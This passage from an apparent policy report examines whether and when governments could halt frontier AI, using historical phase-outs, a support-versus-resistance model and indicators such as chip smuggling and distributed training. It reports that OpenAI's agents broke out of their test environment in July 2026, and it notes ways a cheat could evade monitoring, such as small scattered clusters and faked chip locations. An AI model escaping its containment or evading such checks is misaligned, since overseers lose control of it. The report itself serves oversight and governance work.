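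Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson's *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* checked 25 environmental and workplace safety rules and found that forecasts of total cost were too high for 12 and too low for six. The overestimates are less encouraging than they sound, because one common reason for them was that the rule cut pollution by less than planned and so cost less.

*Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (2011) argues that counting how often forecasts were too high does not prove that forecasters are biased. Suppose nine rules cost $90 million each and a tenth costs $190 million. Someone who forecast $100 million for every rule would be right on average but too high nine times out of ten. A halt to AI could be one of the expensive exceptions, so the fact that most rules cost less than forecast does not mean that a halt would.

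### Leaded gasoline

American companies began adding lead to gasoline in the early 1920s to make engines run smoothly, and doctors warned about it within a few years. In Koretsky and Stegmaier's *Technologies in Decline* (2023), Peter Newman, an academic who campaigned against leaded gasoline, writes that the companies that profited from lead funded research to cast doubt on the danger and bribed officials in some poor countries. They also insisted that adapting cars would cost too much. The World Bank later concluded that getting rid of lead was cheap and technically possible for all cars.

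The harm from leaded fuel was enormous but hard to see. A child who lost a few points of IQ did not look poisoned, and no one could trace the loss to a particular car. In the United States the phase-out began in the 1970s, when studies of children were starting to show the damage. Carmakers had also begun to install catalytic converters to clean exhaust gases, and because lead ruins the converters, a powerful industry now had a reason to want unleaded fuel. The United States banned leaded fuel for road vehicles from 1996. Japan had finished its phase-out ten years earlier, and Algeria, the last country to sell leaded fuel for road vehicles, stopped in July 2021. Many small planes still use leaded fuel because their engines were designed for it.

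### German nuclear power and Russian gas

Nuclear reactors supplied about 22% of Germany's electricity in 2010, and that autumn Angela Merkel's government extended their lives by an average of 12 years. The following March a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima plant in Japan. Within days Merkel suspended the extension for three months and ordered the oldest reactors to shut down. In June parliament voted to close every reactor by the end of 2022, and the last three closed in April 2023.

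Industry warned that Germany's nuclear phase-out would bring blackouts and high prices. The blackouts did not happen. An average German customer lost power for about 15 minutes in 2010 and about 12 in 2022. But the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that closing the first reactors cost society €3–8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution from the coal plants that replaced them. After long court cases, the government also agreed to pay the utilities about €2.4 billion.

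Fukushima only partly explains Germany's decision to phase out nuclear power. Germans had protested against it since the 1970s, and an earlier government had passed a phase-out law in 2002, so Merkel could return to an existing plan. In a country without such a plan or protest movement, an accident might have led only to new safety rules.

Russian gas differs from the other cases because the supplier made most of the cuts itself. Russia provided about 45% of the European Union's gas imports in 2021. After it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, many people called for an embargo, but the head of the chemical company BASF warned that this could destroy the German economy. A group of economists that included Rüdiger Bachmann and Benjamin Moll estimated that an embargo would reduce German GDP by only 0.5% to 3%. The German government sided with industry and refused to impose one.

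Russia then cut the flow itself, and by September it had stopped sending gas through its main pipeline to Germany. German GDP still grew in 2022 and fell by less than 1% in 2023. Companies used less gas and bought it from elsewhere, and a mild winter helped. Russia's share of EU gas imports fell to about 15% within two years. But energy-intensive factories cut production, and EU governments set aside more than €600 billion to protect households and firms from high prices.

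Germany depended less on Russian gas than its government believed, but that belief was enough to keep the government from ending imports voluntarily. Politicians who overestimate how much the economy needs AI could likewise reject a halt, even if the country could cope with one.

### Asbestos and Huawei

Some phase-outs are slow even when few people still defend the technology. American use of asbestos, a fireproof mineral that causes cancer when people inhale its fibers, peaked at about 800,000 metric tons in 1973. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned most asbestos products in 1989, use had already fallen by about 90%, largely because sick workers were suing the manufacturers. The agency estimated that the ban would cost $450–800 million. In 1991 a court overturned most of the ban, ruling that it was more burdensome than the law allowed. The EPA did not ban the last type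 of asbestos still in use until 2024, and it gave some chlorine plants up to 12 years to comply.

Lawsuits therefore did more than the ban to reduce asbestos use. By 2002, companies and insurers had spent about $70 billion on asbestos claims, according to the research organization RAND. But the victims had to fall ill first, often decades after they breathed in the fibers.

The United States decided to remove Huawei's equipment from its phone networks because officials feared that China could use it for spying. Only small carriers, mostly in rural areas, used much of it, and they could buy replacements from Nokia or Ericsson. Even so, the job took longer and cost more than expected. Congress provided $1.9 billion in 2020, but the carriers' approved costs came to about $5 billion. Congress did not make up the difference until December 2024, and many carriers were still replacing equipment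 in 2025.

### Visible harm and substitutes

| Case | Substitute | Producers | Visibility of harm | Compensation | Military interest | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Cheap for sprays, costlier for cooling | Few | High after 1985 | $4.5 billion for developing countries | Forces used them but helped replace them | About 8 years from treaty to end of production in rich countries |
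| Leaded gasoline | Unleaded gasoline | Few makers of the additive | Low | Little | Low | About 20 years in the United States, a century worldwide |
| German nuclear power | Coal, renewables, imports | Four utilities | High, but in Japan | About €2.4 billion | Low | 12 years |
| Russian gas in the EU | Gas from elsewhere, lower use | One supplier | High (war) | Over €600 billion for users | High, in favor of stopping | 2 years for most of it |
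| Asbestos in the United States | Good for most uses | Many | High, but decades late | Companies paid victims | Navies once used it heavily | 35 years from first ban to last |
| Huawei equipment in US networks | Rival equipment | One main supplier | Low | About $5 billion | High, in favor of stopping | Unfinished after 5 years |

In all six cases, people had another way to get what the old technology had given them. Visible harm was less consistent, since neither leaded gasoline nor Huawei equipment did damage that the public could easily see. The exemptions also suggest that substitutes mattered, because the last users were those who had the most trouble finding a replacement: airlines using halon, chlorine plants using asbestos, and owners of small planes using leaded fuel.

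But a substitute alone was not enough to bring about a phase-out. DuPont knew how to make one for CFCs by 1980 and shelved it. The discovery of the ozone hole in 1985, not any change in the chemistry, made people willing to restrict CFCs, and the restrictions made substitutes worth selling. Governments seem to have acted once the harm was visible, and how far they could go depended on the substitutes available.

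Researchers have also warned against explaining phase-outs by substitutes alone. *From terminating to transforming* (2021) finds that policy debates focus too much on substitution and too little on politics. *Have we been here before?*, a review of energy phase-outs in twenty countries, adds infrastructure, public acceptance and the interests of established companies as causes. There are too many causes and too few cases to say exactly how much each one mattered.

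The CFC case supports those who expect a late halt, since governments overcame a large and profitable industry once the danger was clear, although that industry had other products to sell. The case also supports those who want to act early, because more than a decade of extra CFCs went into the atmosphere during the wait for clearer evidence.

### The stops that nobody writes about

People remember the phase-outs that worked. In *Phase-out* (2023), Trencher, Rinscheid and colleagues reviewed 870 publications on phase-outs and found that researchers strongly tend to study well-known targets or single cases. Studies of nuclear phase-outs, for example, surged after Chernobyl and Fukushima.

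Studying only successful phase-outs can make a cause look more powerful than it is. Suppose visible harm preceded all of ten successful phase-outs, but also 80 of 90 failed attempts. Visible harm would then have led to a phase-out in only 10 of 90 cases. This report's six cases include slow and partial stops but no complete failures, and most are famous. Visible harm has not ended the use of cars or the burning of coal, which still kill large numbers of people. Vinichenko and colleagues note that no primary energy source has declined worldwide since the start of the industrial revolution.

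Fukushima allows a fairer comparison, because every country with reactors learned of the same accident at the same time. Germany gave up nuclear power, while France, which got about three-quarters of its electricity from it, kept it. Belgium got about half, and in 2025 it repealed the phase-out law it had passed in 2003. Japan, where the accident happened, shut all its reactors and later restarted some of them. The countries that depended most on nuclear power were less likely to give it up for good, which is consistent with the argument from dependence. But Germany also had the strongest antinuclear movement, and four countries are too few to separate the effect of dependence from that of public opposition.

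### Where AI differs

Supersonic airliners may be the closest parallel to a training-only halt. In 1971 Congress stopped funding an American one because of its cost, noise and possible effects on the atmosphere, and in 1973 regulators banned civilian supersonic flight over land. The ban lasted half a century. Passengers kept the jets they already had, so few minded, and air forces went on flying supersonic planes. But supersonic airliners such as Concorde were never very profitable, whereas companies expect better AI to be worth trillions of dollars.

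Other technologies were also halted before anyone depended on them. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* divides these halts into those that soon ended, such as the 1974 moratorium on combining DNA from different species, and those that became lasting bans, such as the ones on human cloning. It counts the 1958 pause in nuclear testing among the lasting bans because the 1963 treaty followed, but that pause had broken down in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing. So an early halt can still fail, even if it may be easier to start than a late one.

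AI companies also have no obvious equivalent of DuPont's substitutes. DuPont supported a ban because it expected to make more money afterwards, while frontier laboratories would expect to make less after a halt. Luetkehaus and Hoppmann (2024) argue in *Dead End Ahead* that phase-outs can help established companies by pushing them to adapt, as carmakers are doing with electric vehicles. During a halt, AI companies could sell specialized systems for medicine or science, or better products built on old models. These might earn good profits, but probably not enough to justify what investors have paid for the prospect of superintelligence.

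The difference may be even larger for armed forces. An army that cleaned its electronics with water instead of CFCs was no weaker, even if its enemy kept using CFCs. The Pentagon could replace Claude because other companies sold similar models. But armed forces want the next generation of AI to give them an advantage over their rivals, and the only thing that makes up for giving up that advantage is proof that their rivals have given it up too.

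Scientists could detect cheating on the CFC ban by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions fell again after the discovery. A secret training run releases nothing that scientists in another country could measure, so inspectors would have to find the chips.

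A late response was also enough to save the ozone layer, because the damage built up slowly and will mostly heal. The layer is on course to recover by 2066, according to IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026). That is 92 years after Molina and Rowland's warning, and the delay has caused additional skin cancers. By contrast, if an AI system escaped human control for good, stopping production afterwards would not undo it.

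## How the two forces combine over time

AI can become harder to give up and more alarming at the same time. Whether a halt becomes more likely depends on whether dependence or visible harm grows faster, and on how long governments need to act.

### Support, resistance and delay

Let S(t) be political support for a halt at time t, and R(t) the resistance to it. Both weight people and organizations by their influence and how much they care. Let L be the time a government needs to turn a decision into a working halt. A halt succeeds if S stays above R for at least L. Nobody can measure S or R precisely, and the numbers in these three cases are invented.

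**Resistance grows faster than support.** Support starts at 20 points and gains 5 a year, while resistance starts at 40 and gains 10. After six years, support has reached 50 and resistance 100, so the gap has grown from 20 points to 50. Campaigners may still feel that they are winning, because support has more than doubled.

**Support overtakes resistance late.** Support gains 15 points a year instead and catches up with resistance after four years. If L is two years, the laboratories stop in year six. That is soon enough if AI would otherwise escape human control in year eight, but too late if it would escape in year five.

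**An incident lifts support for a few months.** In this example, support for a halt is normally 30 and resistance is 50. An incident adds 40 points of support, and this extra support halves every three months. Support therefore stays above resistance for three months, which is long enough for a government that can halt AI in two months but not for one that needs a year.

Doubling the incident's effect to 80 points would keep support above resistance for only three more months, and keeping it there for a year would take 320 points. If growing dependence had already raised resistance to 70, the original incident would never lift support above it. So even people who count on an accident to bring about a halt have reason to worry about dependence.

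The model is stricter than real politics in one way, because a law or agreement can outlast the alarm that produced it. Regulators agreed on the Basel III banking rules in 2010, after the financial crisis, and gave banks until 2019 to meet the main ones. Opponents of a halt would need to win a new vote to repeal it. The model also treats S and R as separate, although one event, such as an AI-enabled cyberattack, can raise both.

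### What each camp must believe

Since no government has imposed a halt, support is presumably below resistance now. People who want an early halt must therefore believe that campaigning can close the gap soon and that waiting will either widen it or close it too late. In the case where resistance grows faster than support, a campaign that permanently added 30 points to support would succeed today but fail in six years.

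A late halt requires more than faster growth in support. Support must overtake resistance at least L before AI becomes too dangerous to stop, or an incident must keep support above resistance for longer than L. People who see reliance on AI as a reason to continue can accept any of these curves, because the model predicts only whether a halt will happen, not whether it should.

### How fast alarm fades

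News coverage of a disaster often fades within days. Salon's *On Haiti, America's short attention span strikes again* (2010) describes a study of the New York Times that found heavy coverage of natural disasters for about a week. After a gunman killed two journalists during a live broadcast in Virginia in August 2015, Poynter reported that coverage was declining after one week. In 1972, the economist Anthony Downs described this "issue-attention cycle", in which a problem suddenly becomes prominent, then fades from public attention while still largely unsolved.

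Public support for a policy can outlast the news coverage, but the pressure to act on it may fade when the coverage does. After the Sandy Hook school shooting in December 2012, about nine in ten Americans supported background checks for all gun buyers, yet a bill to expand the checks failed in the Senate four months later. New Zealand's parliament banned most semi-automatic weapons less than four weeks after the Christchurch mosque shootings in March 2019, though it also faced weaker resistance, so speed was not the only difference.

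In The Monkey Cage's *Mass Shootings, Gun Control, and Short Attention Spans* (2012), the political scientist Danny Hayes explains that an issue stays in the news mainly while politicians fight over it, because journalists find it hard to build a story around consensus. This is a problem for halting AI, since the disagreement that keeps people interested also makes a law harder to pass.

People also pay attention to harm for longer when it happens near them. Parse.ly's *Hurricanes and wildfires cause spikes in local online attention* found that national interest in hurricanes faded a few days after they hit, but lasted in the worst-affected areas. An AI accident in one city might follow the same pattern. Mass layoffs would be local news in many places at once, and new unemployment figures would bring them back into the headlines every month.

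These examples concern the general public. Alarm has lasted longer among people close to AI. Company leaders were still calling for limits four months after OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment in July 2026. But Congress had passed none of the main bills on frontier AI by early December, so even that alarm has not yet outlasted L.

### Whether a first halt uses up willingness or builds it

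Some supporters of a late halt want to save political will until AI is more dangerous. Katja Grace thinks a first halt would make a second much more likely, because people who now believe a halt is impossible would have seen one happen and governments would already have the machinery for another. In the model, a first halt would raise S and shorten L.

Bostrom worries that a halt that people judge pointless would lower S. Even a failed campaign for a pause can lower S. If governments ignore the campaign and no catastrophe follows, people may stop listening to the campaigners. A pause could also raise R by causing a recession, or by leading AI companies to join forces and play down the risks.

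Both could be right about the same halt. Suppose a disappointing first halt lowers support from 30 to 20 but leaves behind inspectors and rules that cut L from a year to three months. Resistance is still 50. Later, an incident adds 80 points of support, which again fade by half every three months. Without the first halt, support would have stayed above resistance for six months, half the year the government needed. After the first halt, support stays above resistance for a little over four months, but the government needs only three. A first halt that lowered support without leaving inspectors or rules behind would only do harm. A voluntary pause by companies is more likely to have that result than a pause with inspections.

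Covid restrictions had effects of both kinds. Governments and companies learned to develop vaccines in under a year, which should help in the next pandemic. But by September 2021 more than half of American states had passed laws limiting public health powers, partly because voters were angry about lockdowns and mask rules. A halt on training would disrupt daily life much less, so it might provoke less anger. But it might also seem less worthwhile, because people could not see the disaster it prevented.

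Bostrom suggests one way to make a short pause useful. If American and Chinese laboratories were equally advanced and about to build dangerous systems, the two countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that the biggest data centers were idle. Governments could also rehearse this earlier. A pause whose stated purpose was to test inspections would be harder to dismiss as pointless, even if nobody had yet built a dangerous model.

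### Bostrom's model of the best time to launch

Bostrom's timing model, which counts only people alive today, compares the deaths that occur while people wait for superintelligence with the reduction in risk from waiting. It assumes a constant yearly death rate of m₀ = 1/40 without superintelligence, which leaves people an average of 40 years to live, and a rate of m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful launch. If the chance that superintelligence kills everyone starts at p₀ and safety research reduces it at a steady rate r, that chance is p₀e^(−rt) after t years. The best time to launch is when the chance has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

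For example, suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at 20% and research removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year. The first year of waiting cuts the risk by four percentage points, which outweighs the lives lost during that year. After a little over three years, the risk is about 10%, and another year would cut it by only about two points, which is no longer enough to justify waiting. If research removed only a twentieth of the risk each year, the first year would cut it by one point, and launching immediately would be the best choice under the model.

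With the "safety windfall" included, the best plan is usually a short pause once the finished system exists. Bostrom expects company leaders or policymakers to have more choice over this pause than over the pace of development before it. Supporters of an early halt expect them to have less, because resistance would be at its highest by then. A six-month pause at exactly the right moment also requires a very small L. A government that needed a year to stop the laboratories would stop them six months after the pause should have ended.

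Bostrom acknowledges that nobody can simply choose the date, and that the models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

### Acemoglu and Lensman's case for slow adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) examines how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that might turn out to be disastrous. In the model, each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If a disaster comes, the damage is proportional to the new technology's capabilities, and some industries cannot switch back to the old one. Nobody knows in advance whether a disaster will happen, but each year without one makes it less likely.

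Their main result is that adoption should start slowly and speed up only once people are fairly sure the technology is safe. In their example, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the industries that adopt the technology cannot switch back, and the damage is one to five times what an industry produces. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is coming would still be about 8%. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years.

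If the possible damage is large and the new technology improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. One reason to go slowly is that a more capable technology does more damage if it goes wrong. The other is that faster growth makes the distant future so valuable that a few years' delay matters little by comparison. If the possible damage is small, a technology that improves faster should be adopted faster.

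Companies would adopt the technology too quickly because they would bear only part of any damage it caused. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use, or keeping it out of the industries where it could do the most harm until the danger looks smaller.

These remedies limit use. The model does not directly cover a halt on training, because in it the new technology keeps improving whatever anyone decides. It also leaves out the politics of slowing down, since its imaginary planner meets no resistance and acts without delay, so R and L are both effectively zero. The model also fixes the chance that an industry will be unable to switch back, whereas a real industry might lose its old skills gradually, which would strengthen the case for going slowly.

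Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn about the danger equally fast however many industries use the technology. If people learn mainly by using it, slow adoption would delay the evidence that could build support for a halt. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that this could justify trying the technology in a few industries first. An essay in Project Syndicate likewise recommends small experiments and ways to make adoption easier to reverse.

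### Preparing in advance

How quickly a government can impose a halt depends heavily on the kind of halt. In summer 2026 Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls, Fortune (2026) reported, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. So the US government can already stop a release quickly. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the government could also slow development at American companies with little setup time, for instance by temporarily requiring them to use all their computing power to serve customers. Better methods, such as a risk limit enforced by independent assessors, would need more preparation.

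An international halt takes longer because each country has to check that the others are complying. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) finds that whistleblower programs and staff interviews could provide some assurance fairly soon, though they might miss a violation if everyone involved stayed loyal and lied well. Security features inside chips and monitoring devices attached to them could reveal much more, but a determined state could probably get around these measures until researchers had made substantial progress.

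*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) examines how governments responded to past crises and concludes that the response works best when institutions, experts and monitoring already exist, as central banks, finance ministries and the G20 did in the financial crisis. It recommends drafting treaties in advance and agreeing on which dangers would trigger them. The comparison with finance may be too hopeful, because that crisis hit all the major economies at once and regulators understood how it spread. An AI accident might harm one country and leave its rivals arguing about the cause.

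The response to Chernobyl shows that governments can agree on treaties much faster when they have a draft to work from. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September governments had adopted treaties on reporting nuclear accidents and helping each other respond. They could build on guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency had published in the two years before the accident. A treaty on reactor safety took until 1994. The quick treaties also required much less of governments than a halt to AI would, since nobody had to close a reactor.

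Preparation appeals to supporters of both an early and a late halt because a shorter L helps in either case. An early halt could take effect before dependence had grown much further. If support overtook resistance only after four years, cutting L from two years to six months would stop the laboratories after four and a half years instead of six. If preparation cut L to two months, an incident that lifted support for only three months could be enough to bring about a halt. But if support never exceeded resistance, no halt would happen, however well prepared.

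Some people who oppose a halt also have reasons to prepare. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) want governments to avoid overregulating AI now while building the capacity to respond if it proves dangerous. China's leaders have also shown interest in preparing. President Xi Jinping called in April 2025 for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems for AI, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

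Others will object that a government with a ready-made way to halt AI is more likely to use it, perhaps for bad reasons. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could expose secrets and concentrate power, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. Negotiating such safeguards also takes time, as does the technical work. Scher and Thiergart write that developers would have to start early on projects such as data centers that rival states both trust and chips that can run models but not train them. If that work takes three years, a government that begins it the week after an incident will finish long after most voters have stopped thinking about it.

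## Indicators of how fast the chance to halt is shrinking

Peter Barnett warns that nobody knows where the points of no return are. Nobody can predict a model's abilities before its developer trains it, and nobody knows how many scattered chips would be too many or how to test whether a model could start dangerous AI research by itself.

Tracking can show how fast things are changing, even though it cannot locate these points, and that is enough for some decisions. Suppose a government needs two years to organize a halt, and the number of hidden chips doubles every year. If it starts now, there will be four times as many hidden chips as today when the halt takes effect. Waiting a year to start would raise that to eight times.

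A good indicator measures how much a country would lose by halting frontier AI or how well governments could enforce a halt, not just the amount of AI activity. Someone has to publish it regularly, and its users should be able to say in advance what change in it would change their minds.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks the related question of when countries that have limited AI should relax the limit. Finke wants conditions that are accurate and easy to verify, but these aims often conflict, since progress in safety research matters a great deal but is hard to measure. Finke also expects companies with money at stake to try to meet a condition even if doing so doesn't serve its purpose. Companies would likewise try to keep an indicator from triggering a halt, for instance by changing how they count what it measures.

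### Finding the chips

Epoch AI, a private research group that studies trends in AI, has no power to inspect data centers, but it finds many of them through satellite images, building permits and company statements. Cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations make large sites recognizable. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the group's database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%.

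However, this figure also rises when Epoch AI does more research, even if chips are spreading out. Epoch often misses sites that use less than 100 megawatts, and someone trying to cheat would probably choose a small site.

A halt could become harder to enforce even while five companies' share of AI computing power rises, because everyone else's computing power is growing too. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Everyone else's share fell from 37% to 29%, but their computing power would have shrunk only if the world total had grown by less than about 28%. The total grew much faster than that. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

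Some chips have already evaded government controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's stock. This figure combines two estimates. The first is the number of chips mentioned in indictments and news reports, corrected for false allegations and undetected cases. The second is the number of sellers in China's gray market multiplied by their likely sales. The true figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling is detected.

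The estimate for 2025 is three times that for 2024, partly because tighter American export rules made smuggling more attractive. With just 1% of the smuggled total, about 6,600 H100s, a developer could reach MIRI's proposed treaty limit of 10^24 FLOP in under two days.

But the Chinese government may know about smuggled chips and could declare them under a treaty. The estimate is a better indicator of how many chips are missing from the records Americans would use to check China's declaration. For example, the Singaporean company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, examined six months of government records on diverted chips and thinks its findings "almost certainly understate the true volume".

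Comparing customs records is a cheaper way to check for smuggling, and researchers can repeat it every year. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If that gap closed and no similar gap opened elsewhere, that would be good evidence that smuggling had fallen.

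The number of companies designing AI chips matters less than the number of factories making them. The total computing power of Google-designed chips shipped per quarter doubled in the third quarter of 2026, but TSMC makes both these chips and Nvidia's, so the same inspectors could count both. Factories outside this supply chain would be a bigger problem. Epoch AI expects Huawei, which relies on Chinese factories, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% as much by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. If that figure rose to 20%, inspecting Chinese factories would become almost as important as inspecting TSMC.

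### Training on fewer or scattered chips

The sites in a distributed training run mostly work separately and exchange updates only occasionally, so they can use ordinary internet connections. If no time were lost to coordination, a hundred hidden clusters of 16 H100s each could together perform 10^24 FLOP in a week, while a single cluster would need almost two years.

In late 2024 the startup Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights on machines on three continents. It used at most 14 machines at a time, each with eight H100s. The model was trained on a trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP at roughly six operations per weight for each token. Each machine was small enough to escape monitoring under MIRI's draft treaty, but the whole run used six times the compute at which the treaty would require approval.

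A similar run above 10^24 FLOP would show that limiting cluster size no longer prevents forbidden training. Frontier companies and smaller groups continue to publish better methods. Barnett suggests that governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a skilled cheat might disguise that traffic. Public research is also an incomplete guide because it would not include secret runs.

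Better training methods and data reduce the number of chips needed to reach a given level of ability. Estimates of how quickly this happens vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found a two- to sixfold improvement in efficiency each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* found that the least computation any model had used to reach each level of ability halved about every two months. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, held data and model size fixed and found an improvement of only about 1.6-fold a year.

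These estimates measure different things. Gundlach's leaves out better training data, which may account for most of the progress, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. MIRI's is more relevant to a halt, because anyone violating the halt would use every available shortcut to reach a known level of ability. But MIRI's estimate partly reflects how much easier it is to catch up than to lead. For example, a developer can train a cheap model on the answers of an expensive one.

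A halt might itself slow progress in algorithmic efficiency. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it estimates for 2017 to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes that help more as computation grows. These were the switch to an early version of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and data. If nobody could train larger models, further gains of this kind would be smaller.

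If Gundlach's rate is right, the compute needed to train a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would not fall below 10^24 FLOP for almost ten years. New evidence for a rate that low would make a late halt look much easier to enforce.

### The gap between open and closed models

The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones. The size of that gap suggests how long governments would have to act after the first dangerous model appears, before a similar one is released that nobody could recall. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January.

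Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap in cyber abilities between open-weight and frontier models at six to seven months in October. The British government's AI safety institute had estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). These figures cover only cyber abilities, so they do not show that the overall gap is widening.

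The four-month figure may also be too low. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests suggest. That would give governments about eight months, still too little for a halt that takes a year or more to organize. If the gap grew to two years, a late halt would be more plausible. A shrinking gap is harder to interpret, because it could mean that open-weight developers were speeding up or that the leading laboratories were slowing down.

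### AI research done by AI

If AI took over AI research, limits on what human researchers may work on would achieve much less. The clearest measured trend is in OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that this use, valued at the prices outside customers pay, had been doubling roughly every month. At that rate it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, so the trend cannot last long.

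This figure measures how much AI the researchers use, not how much of the research AI does. They might use ten times as much AI and finish their work only slightly faster. Anthropic's figure, that AI writes more than 80% of its new code, has a similar weakness because writing code is only part of research.

A more revealing test would be to take AI away from a few randomly chosen research teams for several weeks. AI would be a convenience if their projects took 10% longer, but it would be doing most of the work if they took ten times as long. Barnett wants governments to require companies to report on dangerous capabilities and to pay particular attention to the automation of AI research. Those reports could include the results of such tests.

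Epoch AI found that 25% of new mathematics papers posted online in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, but only 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution. Researchers could do the same count for papers on AI, but it would miss much of the laboratories' most valuable work, which they keep secret.

### Signs that a halt is becoming easier

One indicator of progress toward the "Off Switch" that Barnett and Scher propose is how many verification tools have survived a serious attack. For example, a chip could help prove its location by answering signals from servers in known places, because signals from farther away take longer. But Scher and Thiergart point out that someone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location.

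In spring 2026 MIRI published work on detecting secret distributed training and on adding defenses to existing data centers. The research is useful, but the number of papers shows only how much work is being done. One device that both American and Chinese engineers had tried and failed to break would be much stronger evidence that a halt could be verified. Permission for foreign inspectors to enter data centers would also be a large step.

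The legal indicator is whether a government can stop a training run or only a release. A law already in force that covered training would change the outlook more than another voluntary promise.

In talks between the United States and China, an exchange of information that each side could check would be a good sign. Barnett suggests starting with the locations of major data centers and reports on the abilities of unreleased models. Each country could compare the other's list of data centers with satellite images. A joint statement about AI safety would be weaker evidence, because it would be easy for both governments to issue.

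### The indicators together

The table adds one measure each for the economy, withdrawal, the military, political money and public opinion. "Harder" and "easier" indicate whether the trend makes a halt harder or easier.

| Indicator | Source | Latest value | Direction | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity at known large sites | Epoch AI | 46%, December 2026 | Unclear | Rises with Epoch AI's own research |
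| Capacity owned by five companies | Epoch AI | 71%, end of 2025 | Unclear | Ignores how many chips others have |
| Chips smuggled to China | Epoch AI | 660,000 H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Harder | Much smuggling goes undetected |
| Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's | Epoch AI | Under 4%, 2026 | Easier | Covers one company |
| Training on scattered small clusters | Prime Intellect | At least 6 × 10^22 FLOP, 2024 | Harder | Misses secret runs |
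| Yearly fall in computation needed | Gundlach; MIRI | 1.6- to 60-fold | Harder | Methods disagree |
| Lag of open-weight models | Epoch AI | 4 months, May 2026 | Unclear | Public tests may understate it |
| Coding-agent use by OpenAI researchers | Epoch AI | Doubling monthly, October 2026 | Harder | Measures use, not results |
| Readiness of verification tools | Scher and Thiergart | Most needed years of work, 2024 | Unclear | Nobody updates it regularly |
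| US law that can stop training | Congress | None of the main bills passed, December 2026 | Unchanged | A law may be weak or slow to take effect |
| US–China limit on training | The two governments | None, December 2026 | Unchanged | Misses secret talks |
| Net effect of data center boom on US GDP | Furman | 0.3%, third quarter of 2026 | Harder | Leaves out stock prices |
| Output lost after withdrawal | Bonabi and colleagues | 6.4%, 2023 | Probably harder | Old, and covers only programmers |
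| Time to replace a military model | Pentagon | About six months for 90% of classified work, 2026 | Unclear | The replacement was also AI |
| Election spending by AI committees | White | $79 million, 2026 | Harder | May not change results |
| Voters who call AI a top issue | AP-NORC | 35%, October 2026 | Probably easier | 85% named the economy |

### Measures that mislead

Gross capital spending gets more attention than most of these indicators but is less useful. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts American investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking at 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026. That figure includes imported equipment and doesn't measure whether customers could manage without the resulting services.

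User numbers are also a poor measure of dependence, because someone who could go back to a search engine in a minute counts as much as someone who can no longer do their job without AI.

Reports of ever-larger data centers can mislead readers about how hard a halt would be. The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which shows that AI is growing fast. But inspectors can watch one site with a million chips more easily than 10,000 sites with 100 chips each. The number of smuggling prosecutions is just as ambiguous, because it can rise when smuggling increases or when police get better at catching smugglers.

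### When the signals conflict

Suppose that at the start of 2027, training a dangerous model takes 10^27 FLOP, and all the world's hidden chips combined can perform 10^25 FLOP in a year. Secret developers would then need 100 times as much computation as those chips can perform in a year. During the year, the share of chips at known sites rises from 46% to 60%, and the share of voters who call AI a top issue rises from 35% to 50%. But the hidden chips' total computing power doubles, and the computation needed to train the dangerous model falls to a third.

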